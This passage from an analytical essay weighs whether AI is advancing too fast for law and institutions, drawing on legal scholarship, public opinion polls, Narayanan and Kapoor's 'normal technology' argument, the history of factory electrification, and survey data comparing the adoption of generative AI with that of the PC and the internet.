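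"Obsolete" is almost as hard to define as "behind". João Pedro Favaretto Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 works that called laws obsolete and found that only a handful tried to define the word. He proposes that a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and made it less likely to have mostly good effects. People may have stopped obeying it, it may no longer achieve its purpose, the purpose may have disappeared, or the rule may have started to do harm.

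On this definition, facts alone can't settle whether a rule is obsolete. Two teachers could agree that half the class uses chatbots for essays and still disagree about the rule, because one sets homework for practice and the other sets it for grades. Salvador also found that about a third of the works didn't mention technological change as a cause of legal change. Their main complaint was that legislatures pass statutes and then forget to repeal them, which would be a problem even without new technology.

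### Jasanoff's criticism of the lag story

In *Making Order* (2007), Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme on science, technology and society, offers an explanation for why the lag story is so persuasive. Judges have to justify their decisions by citing statutes and precedents, so they tend to present new ideas as old ones, while scientists, who win prizes and patents for originality, do the opposite. On her account, an observer who takes both professions at their word will see inventive science and reactive law, even where a court has done something quite new.

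Jasanoff's example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that no ruling about patents would stop scientists from exploring, any more than King Canute could command the tides. He understated the Court's influence, because recognising a new kind of property opened the way to new investment and research in biotechnology. She calls this co-production, meaning that law and science shape each other and neither simply leads.

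She acknowledges that Ogburn thought society could be inventive too, but she cites an objection from the sociologist Neil Smelser. Smelser reviewed Ogburn's work half a century later and disputed the idea that science inevitably leads the law. When the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, commentators emphasized the social science in the case, but Smelser argued that the research only supported a moral consensus that had been building for years.

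These cases show that law can lead technological change, but not how often it does. They are also compatible with a gap between technology and regulation, because a court that makes an invention more profitable may speed up an industry without speeding up its regulators. The criticism works better against the assumption that technology develops at its own pace, since patents and liability rules affect how fast companies choose to go.

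Jasanoff takes this further with Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay about gene editing. They object to treating the editing of human embryos as inevitable, as in the biologist Craig Venter's remark that "the question is when, not if". If people accept that, they no longer get to discuss whether to do it.

Their main historical case is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists recommended safety rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The response was fast enough to look like a success to anyone who worries about slow institutions, but a narrow group chose which problems it addressed. The scientists concentrated on the danger that an engineered microbe might escape from a laboratory. They left out ethics, the deliberate release of modified organisms, and what the technology might do to farmers. Those questions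 came back later as bitter disputes over genetically modified crops.

### One premise, several remedies

People who agree that technology moves faster than law disagree widely about how to respond. Amodei and the AI employees who signed the open letter want ways to slow AI down. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem that implies controlling technology in advance. Others reply that if statutes are always late, governments should rely instead on soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and other informal arrangements that people can revise quickly but courts usually can't enforce.

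The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) favors less legislation in *Law Proofing the Future*. He describes a pattern much like Orben's, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church, for instance, first praised printing as a "divine art" and later saw it as a threat.

He argues that lawmakers can't know enough about a fast-changing technology to write good rules for it, and that large companies end up shaping the rules because they have the most at stake and the best lobbyists. Agencies then find it hard to update the rules because rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky. He also argues that the general law of fraud, contract and negligence applies to new technologies without amendment. He concludes that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it".

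Dickinson cites a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check that users are adults to support the worry about large companies. Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, also small, said it didn't have the means to comply. This is a fair example of a rule that falls hardest on newcomers, but it doesn't show whether the law protected any children.

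Amodei would therefore make laboratories wait and Dickinson would make legislators wait, but both can appeal to the speed of technology. Even the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, concedes that the pace of innovation "feels overwhelming at times", in a text that warns about the downsides of restrictive policies.

The premise may still be true, but it settles very little. People who accept it can favor different responses because they disagree about whether harm can be repaired afterwards, for example, or whether governments or companies are more likely to make serious mistakes. On the first question, Ogburn's injured workers are a difficult case for Dickinson. They lived under the kind of general, judge-made law he recommends, but what finally helped them was statutes written for the problem.

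### What the polls measure

In opinion polls, most US adults say AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 61% to 65% of each age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held this view, including majorities in both parties. 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

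The similarity between age groups in the Pew result is interesting because their experience with chatbots differs so much. Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more than three times as likely to have heard a lot about chatbots, and more than four times as likely to use them daily.

This counts against one simple explanation, that people say "too quickly" because they personally can't keep up with the tools. If that were the main reason, older people would probably say it much more often. The test isn't decisive, because other differences between the generations might hide the effect. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with 48% expecting it to be negative compared with 35% of the oldest group, and that pessimism could lead more of them to say "too quickly" even though they are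 more at ease with chatbots. A pollster could separate the two influences by comparing users and non-users of the same age.

People who think "too fast" is a frame may attribute such uniform answers to a mood picked up from the news, while those who think the gap is real may say that people of all ages can see the same slow legislature. Both explanations fit the numbers. The question doesn't specify what AI is too fast for, so a student worried about finding a first job and a pensioner worried about fraud would give the same answer without agreeing about any particular institution.

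Pollsters could find out more by asking the same people about several technologies, including some that have hardly changed in years. If 60% said that all of them were advancing too quickly, the answer would mostly reflect a general attitude. Pollsters could also ask about AI in schools, comparing parents at schools that have reorganised their homework with parents at schools that haven't. If both groups gave the same answer, whether schools adapt would seem to make little difference to what people say.

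The polls are much better evidence of what people want than of how far institutions lag behind AI. "Too quickly" is partly a value judgement, and people can prefer a slower pace without measuring that lag. A government deciding whether to slow AI down has good reason to consider a 64% majority, even if it learns nothing from the poll about how far behind the courts are.

### A familiar claim can still be true

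If the sceptics are right that people always say "too fast" about new technologies, then their saying it about AI is no evidence that it is true or false. Suppose that two out of every ten new technologies outpace the institutions around them, and that people raise the alarm about all ten. An alarm about the next technology would leave its chance of outpacing institutions at two in ten. Finding out whether AI is changing too fast requires looking at AI itself and at particular institutions.

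A large AI company might welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford, as Dickinson warns, and a company that calls regulation premature might be protecting its profits. Politicians can win votes by taking either side. These motives are reasons to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false.

Some past complaints were also correct. An American who said in 1890 that the law on workplace injuries had not kept up with machinery would have been right. Although Orben is skeptical of panics about technology, she thinks someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful one, if nobody has already.

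People can also be right that a new technology is dangerous but wrong about why. Jones retells a story from 1896, a few months after the discovery of X-rays, when an American trade journal reported one writer's fear that people with X-ray cameras would look through brick walls and end private life. X-rays did turn out to be dangerous, but because of their radiation.

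## The view that AI spreads slowly enough for society to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat "too fast" as a factual claim and think it is false. Their case therefore depends on how quickly AI is spreading, unlike the case made by people who call the phrase a frame. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, slowly enough for people and institutions to adjust. They describe this as their median expectation and admit that they can't be certain.

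In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that will determine its own future. They think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turns out to be normal, so they prefer resilience, meaning measures that limit damage when something goes wrong. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

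### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI reaches society into four stages, which are invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan follows one example through these stages. Researchers develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A company builds one into an editor for writing code, and a few individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Eventually, people may come to expect software tailored to each of them.

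Narayanan and Kapoor think that most benefits and harms come from using AI rather than developing it, so they expect their argument to hold however fast the models improve. METR's finding that time horizons double every 3.6 months therefore doesn't refute their argument. A critic would have to show that people's use of AI is changing almost as fast as the models, or that serious harm doesn't depend on widespread use.

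"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Its main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the medical software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This helped the tool identify cases in old records, where doctors had already spotted the illness, but not in patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed yet.

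Errors like the sepsis tool's are hard to find before a system is in use, which gives hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. But the sepsis tool is odd evidence for slow diffusion. It shows why institutions should be cautious, but also that some aren't, since hospitals were already using it when its failures came to light.

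Outside such fields, developers still have to learn from experience, which can be slow. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through trial and correction, but it took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Organisations also rely on tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. Developers may have to acquire it one industry, or even one firm, at a time, and privacy rules limit what firms can share with them.

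People also need time to change their routines, even when a product is free and becomes available everywhere overnight. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Taking hours of use and cost into account, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI has spread faster than the personal computer. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials or tests of an economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect societies to let AI developers rapidly increase the number of these experiments, and don't think societies should.

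The argument's most important claim is that AI can spread no faster than individuals, organisations and institutions adapt. This is convincing when the institution that must adapt also decides whether to adopt the technology. A hospital, for example, can refuse to use a sepsis tool until it has tested it. But a school can't control its pupils' use of chatbots at home, so that use can spread while the school's rules stay the same.

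### Why electric factories took forty years

The main historical evidence for this view comes from the economic historian Paul David. In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers were improving quickly while productivity grew slowly. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator, but warned against taking the analogy too literally. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes in detail what happened inside factories as they adopted electric power.

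A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected them to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or factory.

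Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a motor probably first drove factory machinery a year later. For some time, most manufacturers who bought motors put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. They could then switch off the machines in a department that had no work. Coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so factories saved less than 1% of those costs.

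The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes anywhere in the building. Factories became cleaner and brighter, and workers could control the speed of each machine more precisely. By 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker was reporting that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. But unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War, so ignorance of the benefits can't explain the whole delay.

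Devine gives figures that show how little the first half of the switch did for output per hour:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked in manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 14% in the first of these decades, 12% in the second and 72% in the third. Narayanan and Kapoor, following David, say the productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to arrive after Edison's first central power station.

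Machines, electricity supply and factory buildings also had to change in the meantime. Toolmakers had designed their machines to run off belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for unit drive. Factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57%. Builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, because walls and roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting.

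David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, think the most important obstacle to electrifying factories was that the old ones still worked, so owners had little to gain from replacing them with buildings designed for electricity. Utility power became much cheaper after about 1914, and good conditions for investment in the 1920s encouraged firms to build new plants. Total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) had grown by less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

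Higher wages gave employers another reason to reorganise, besides electricity. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. It is also hard to check what happened in individual factories. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that the original records of the manufacturing census no longer exist, and uses records from North Carolina instead.

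The history of factory electrification is good evidence that a technology's largest benefits can come long after its invention, when people have rebuilt their work around it. It is weaker evidence that AI's benefits will take 40 years to arrive. An insurance office that adopts a chatbot has to reorganise its staff and decide who checks the chatbot's work, but it doesn't have to demolish its building or wait for a power company to lay cables. Nobody knows how long reorganising the work alone would have taken in the factories.

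Slow diffusion also does not guarantee that society will adapt in time. American industry took decades to mechanise, yet Ogburn estimated that the law on injured workers came about half a century late. Factory owners had a strong interest in reorganising production but much less in paying for accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is mostly about how long organisations take to benefit from a technology, but people who say AI is changing too fast are mostly worried about how long society takes to limit the harm.

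### ITIF's shorter argument

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, reaches a similar conclusion from AI's history. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* says the mathematics of neural networks, on which modern AI relies, dates from the 1940s, machine learning from the 1950s, and the shift from hand-written rules to statistics from the 1990s. ITIF attributes the success of recent systems to more data and cheaper computing rather than a fundamental breakthrough. Past technologies brought pollution, fraud and accidents, and people dealt with these by adapting their rules and practices. ITIF expects the same of AI and opposes stringent regulation based on the idea that AI is unique.

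ITIF also asks whether AI will change life as much as electricity did, with its lights, refrigerators and telephones, or even as much as the internet did between 1995 and 2020. That is a fair question for anyone who takes AI's importance for granted. But AI's long history is weak evidence of how fast it is changing now. Ideas can develop for 80 years and then produce rapid change once computing becomes cheap enough, which is close to ITIF's own explanation of recent progress. AI could also turn out to matter less than electricity and still disrupt schools before they are ready.

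### How the predictions have fared

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view. He said it holds unless and until some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He takes this possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different and says a lot of adaptation will be needed.

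He also found it ironic that he and Kapoor had been writing about how lawyers and journalists should adapt, but software engineers and AI researchers had to do so first. This fits their theory, because several of the usual delays are short for programmers. They already work on computers, can often test code with little effort, and include the people who build the AI tools.

The prediction of gradual economic effects has held so far. Even Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who thinks most people have underestimated it, agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect no large effects by 2026, but so would someone who expects a sudden change in 2028.

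Radiology supports one part of this view, that AI often helps professionals without replacing them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect magazine reports that it employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Mayo's use of so many models fits less well with the idea that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, though one rich hospital may not be typical.

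Other predictions are still open. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and believers in much faster change predict that AI will reach the top of existing benchmarks (standard tests of its abilities) by 2028, but will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. The benchmark prediction is well on its way to coming true. The 2025 essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A tie would be consistent with this prediction, but repeated clear wins for AI would refute it.

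In *AI 2027*, the rival scenario in that joint statement, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the jump to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it. Narayanan's exception for a discontinuity could therefore matter within a few years.

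That exception also makes his view harder to test. If AI suddenly changed the economy, he could say that a discontinuity had arrived and that the theory had been right until then. Narayanan and Kapoor could guard against this by naming a figure in advance, such as a share of working hours that AI would not reach by 2030. They acknowledge the general danger in their guide, where they write that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

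In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters (2026), a critic of educational technology, objects to the name and treats calling AI "normal" as a rhetorical move. The word does make resistance sound unreasonable, much as "too fast" makes delay sound sensible. But her objection doesn't help answer the factual question of how quickly AI spreads.

### Forecasts that expected too little

The record of past forecasts is the best evidence against relaxing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have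 been fairly accurate.

Todd was more bullish than most but still underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

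Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that these are measures of AI's capabilities, and that their argument never relied on slow progress in capabilities. But Todd also scored forecasts of use and sales. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. According to Todd, they had reached $100 billion by July.

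The forecast error was much smaller for work tasks than for mathematics, roughly as one would expect if people take up AI more slowly than laboratories improve it. A figure of 5.7% also leaves most work untouched by AI. But the forecasts were all too low, so a ministry that gave itself ten years to retrain teachers because experts expected slow progress may have less time than it thought.

### Where the delays might fail

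The adoption delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe protect society best from harms that depend on many organisations reorganising, such as sudden mass unemployment. Some other effects, such as fraud, can occur before AI is widely adopted, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

Even those delays might shrink. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once machines can do a task, it becomes cheap and people move on to other work, including specifying what AI should do and checking the results. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) disagrees in *AI is not a normal technology*, and sees no reason why AI couldn't learn those jobs too, including managing other AI systems, because companies can pay people to record themselves at work and train models on the recordings. If this training works widely, tacit knowledge will slow AI down much less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.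 But it still has to work for each kind of job, and a recording of a nurse's shift doesn't show what she noticed and decided to ignore.

AI could also help institutions adapt, much as outside help made electrification easier for manufacturers. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because the gains from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, depended on setting it up well. AI agents might do similar work for a hospital or a tax office by mapping its procedures, rewriting its old software and training its staff.

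This possibility weakens the claim that institutions must fall behind, because it gives them a way to move faster. It also weakens the reassurance that AI has to wait for slow human reorganisation, since firms could use the same help to adopt AI sooner. Much would depend on who got the help first, and on how much of the delay comes from paperwork rather than disagreement. An AI system could draft new homework rules for a school in minutes, but teachers, parents and the exam board would still have to agree on what homework is for.

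## Is AI being adopted faster than earlier technologies?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Guterres says AI reached a billion people in two years, while the internet took 15. Both could be right, because Guterres counts users, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider cost and hours of use.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated these lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags than older ones.

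Few countries kept a record of their first telephone or tractor, so Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from the way use grew afterwards. In simplified form, their curve is:

y = β1 + β2·t + β3·ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much a country produces with the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention, and D is the lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. β1 raises or lowers the whole curve, β2 captures steady long-run growth, and β3 sets how strongly use responds to the time since arrival. The logarithm of the years since arrival makes growth steep at first and flatter later, because it rises by 0.69 between the first and second years but by only 0.05 between the twentieth and twenty-first. For example, telephones had probably arrived in a country recently if their use was still climbing steeply in 1920, and decades earlier if growth had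 flattened out.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years. Electricity took 49 years, cars 39, PCs 14 and the internet 6. Overall, it estimates that the lag fell from about 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

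The 15-year figure is puzzling because the only two technologies in their data from after 2000, 3G and 4G mobile networks, have average lags of 7 and 2 years. The 13 technologies invented since 1950 have an average lag of about 17 years, which is much closer to 15. Lags clearly fell on either reading, but part of the fall may be an artefact of the kind that affected Toffler's household appliances. Norway introduced 4G in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country in the study could have a 4G lag longer than 14 years. The estimates are also rough. Fink and colleagues discarded 43% of their country-technology pairs because the results were too imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology long before it was invented.

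A company can release a chatbot to most of the world on the day it is ready, so AI's adoption lag in many countries is probably close to zero. This continues the trend towards shorter lags, but it also removes an advantage late adopters used to have. A country that got electricity decades after its neighbours, for example, could copy their wiring rules.

### Arrival and depth of use

A country counts as having adopted the telephone once it has one exchange, even if hardly anyone there can make a call. Economists therefore separate when a technology arrives from how intensively people use it, and β1 partly captures this intensity. Two countries could receive a technology in the same year and have curves of the same shape, but one curve could be far below the other.

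The gap can also be measured in years. Fink and colleagues note that Vietnam did not reach the 1980 American level of PCs per person until 1994, a lag of 14 years. Across all 31 technologies, they estimate that developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as rich ones. For the internet, the estimate is about 44%, even though it took only six years to arrive in the average country.

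Fink and colleagues measure 4G by counting the people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. On that measure the pattern seems to reverse, with developing economies at 135% of the rich countries' level. This is good evidence of how quickly companies put up masts, but rather weak evidence of how much people use 4G.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) found that differences in adoption lags explain a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity explain its growth in the twentieth. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) examined about 115 technologies and found that their spread does not follow the usual S-shaped curve once intensity is included.

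### A survey modelled on 1984

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the adoption of AI and the PC in the United States by copying an old questionnaire. In October 1984, the US Census Bureau's monthly labour survey asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" Forty years later, Bick and colleagues defined generative AI for workers, named a few products such as ChatGPT, and then asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

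Bick and colleagues asked more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 the question in August and November 2024, through the online Real-Time Population Survey. The company that runs the survey draws on a panel of about 15 million volunteers. Because the panel is not a random sample, they weighted the answers to match government figures on characteristics including age, education, employment and occupation.

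Even after weighting, people who fill in online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with technology. To check this, Bick and colleagues compared their results with a February 2024 Pew survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, and the online survey found 29% some months later, so the online panel doesn't seem very unusual.

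In their working paper, Bick and colleagues found that 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs two years after ChatGPT's release. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC's release, 25% of workers used a computer for theirs. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. They concluded that AI had spread about as fast as the PC at work and much faster elsewhere.

The questions about use outside work differ slightly, because in 1984 the Census Bureau asked only about computers at home, while using AI on a phone counts anywhere outside work. This can't explain much of the gap between 5% and 34%, because few people in 1984 would have had a computer to use anywhere except at home, at work or in a classroom.

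The work question referred to "a computer", so the 25% presumably includes clerks and airline agents who used terminals connected to mainframes, which many offices had installed before the IBM PC existed. If so, the comparison overstates PC adoption at work, and AI's lead there is larger than it looks.

### Why the published figures are higher

The version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in *Management Science* in 2026 has higher figures for the same 2024 surveys. The estimate of overall use rose from about 40% to 45% because of an experiment with the order of the questions.

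In 2024, respondents were first asked whether they had heard of generative AI, and anyone who said no skipped the remaining questions. In August 2025, Bick and colleagues kept this order for one randomly chosen group and asked a second group about use straight away. In the first group, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. Among those who said they had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups, so the old order had missed some users. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people said no to avoid further questions.

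They then reweighted the 2024 answers to correct for this, assuming that the old order lowered the figures by a similar amount in both years. That seems reasonable, because under the old order the share who had heard of generative AI barely moved even as use grew. It was 79.4% in August 2024 and 79.6% a year later, possibly because some fixed share of people click no regardless.

In the corrected figures, 33% of workers used AI for their jobs in August 2024 and 31% in November, compared with 25% for the PC. Outside work, the figures were 36% and 39%, compared with 5% for the PC. In the published abstract, 27% instead refers to the share of workers who had used AI for work in the previous week. An October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* already had the 45% figure but still called work adoption "as fast as" the PC's. The published version calls it "faster".

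### The figures since 2024

Bick and colleagues have repeated the survey every quarter. The table combines their three series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026). The work column covers only employed people.

| Quarter | Any use | For work | Outside work |
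|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| Second, 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 45.9% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 49.7% |
| Second, 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 54.8% |

Comparing AI use in the last quarter of 2025 with computer use in 1984 is fairer than the original comparison, because ChatGPT and the IBM PC were each three years old at those points. 41% of workers used AI in that quarter, compared with 25% who used computers in 1984.

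Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) also puts adoption at 62% in May 2026. That figure probably comes from Bick and colleagues' survey, since the lab compiles other researchers' surveys, including theirs. Among the surveys it tracks, Gallup's and Bick and colleagues' show use for work still rising towards 50%, while one by Hartley and colleagues shows a decrease. Firms report lower adoption than workers do. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI in late 2025.

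Edison Research found a much steeper rise, from 52% of adults using AI weekly in February 2026 to 65% in May. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) describes this as among the fastest growth in the history of consumer media. According to Edison Research's *AI Usage in America* (2026), the sample was about 1,000 adults. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points, so it is unlikely to explain the full 13-point rise. But a survey five times as large found a four-point rise in overall use over roughly the same months, and a single jump in a small survey is weak evidence that AI's growth is among the fastest in history.

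### When did the computer start?

A chart of adoption against "years since introduction" depends on which year is chosen as the introduction. Bick and colleagues say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They date the PC from 1981, when IBM released the first model to sell over a million, but the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 went on sale in 1977. If the count starts in 1977, computers took seven years instead of three to reach a quarter of workers, and AI's lead becomes very large.

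The internet's measured adoption speed depends even more on the chosen start date. One estimate starts in 1995, when the US government opened the network to commercial traffic, and has the internet reaching 20% of Americans two years later. Fink and colleagues start in 1983, which makes it 14 years. AI adoption would also look slower if the count started with GPT-3 in 2020 instead of ChatGPT, or with the mathematics of the 1940s, as ITIF might prefer.

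The *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, has a chart of this kind. It concludes that each general purpose technology, from electrification to generative AI, has spread faster in the United States than the one before. That may be true, but changing a few starting dates could change the order.

One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the start and measure how fast use grows once it is under way. The table does this with Bick and colleagues' figures. Its last column gives b, the growth rate in the logistic formula, assuming that everyone eventually adopts the technology.

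| Technology | Period | Share of people using it | Points gained per year | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1984 to 2003 | 20% to 70% | 2.6 | 0.12 |
| Internet | 1997 to 2002 | 20% to 60% | 8.0 | 0.36 |
| Generative AI | August 2024 to May 2026 | 45% to 62% | 9.8 | 0.40 |

By this measure, AI is spreading more than three times as fast as the PC did and only slightly faster than the internet did. Hybrid corn spread even faster in Iowa in the 1930s, with a b of about 1. The comparison is approximate because the internet figures cover people of all ages, while the AI and PC figures cover only working-age adults. The b for AI also depends on the assumed ceiling, and rises to 0.57 if AI use will level off at 80%.

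AI use grew far faster at first than it has since. It rose from close to zero in the month ChatGPT came out to 45% in August 2024, 21 months later. Projecting a b of 0.40 backwards from August 2024 would put use at about 29% in the month of ChatGPT's release. A forecaster who extended the early pace would have expected almost every working-age American to be using AI by the autumn of 2026.

### Price and hours

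Price probably explains much of that early jump. PCs were expensive in 1984, and people who wanted the internet in the 1990s needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that most people already owned. Price would also help explain why computers were five times as common at work as at home in 1984, since employers usually paid for the ones at work. But price is unlikely to be the only cause, because people had fewer reasons to want a computer at home before the internet.

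A low price makes adoption weaker evidence that a technology is valuable. People will try a free chatbot if it might be slightly useful, but a family in 1984 had to expect a computer to be very useful before buying one. Bick and colleagues make the same point, and add that similar adoption rates at work don't imply that AI and PCs bring equal benefits.

This is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's two objections to the comparison. They also object that it ignores hours of use, since a secretary in 1984 could spend the whole working day at a word processor. They argue that, depending on the measure, AI may well have spread much more slowly than the PC.

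Bick and colleagues asked workers how many days they had used AI in the previous week and had them pick a range for the time they used it on a typical day, such as 15 minutes to an hour. Someone who picked that range and used AI on all five days of a 40-hour week used it for between 1.25 and 5 hours, or 3% to 12.5% of the week. The estimates for all workers are wide because these ranges are wide. The working paper estimated that AI assisted 1% to 5% of all US work hours in late 2024, and the published version gives 1% to 7%. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) later gave 2.0% to 8.1%.

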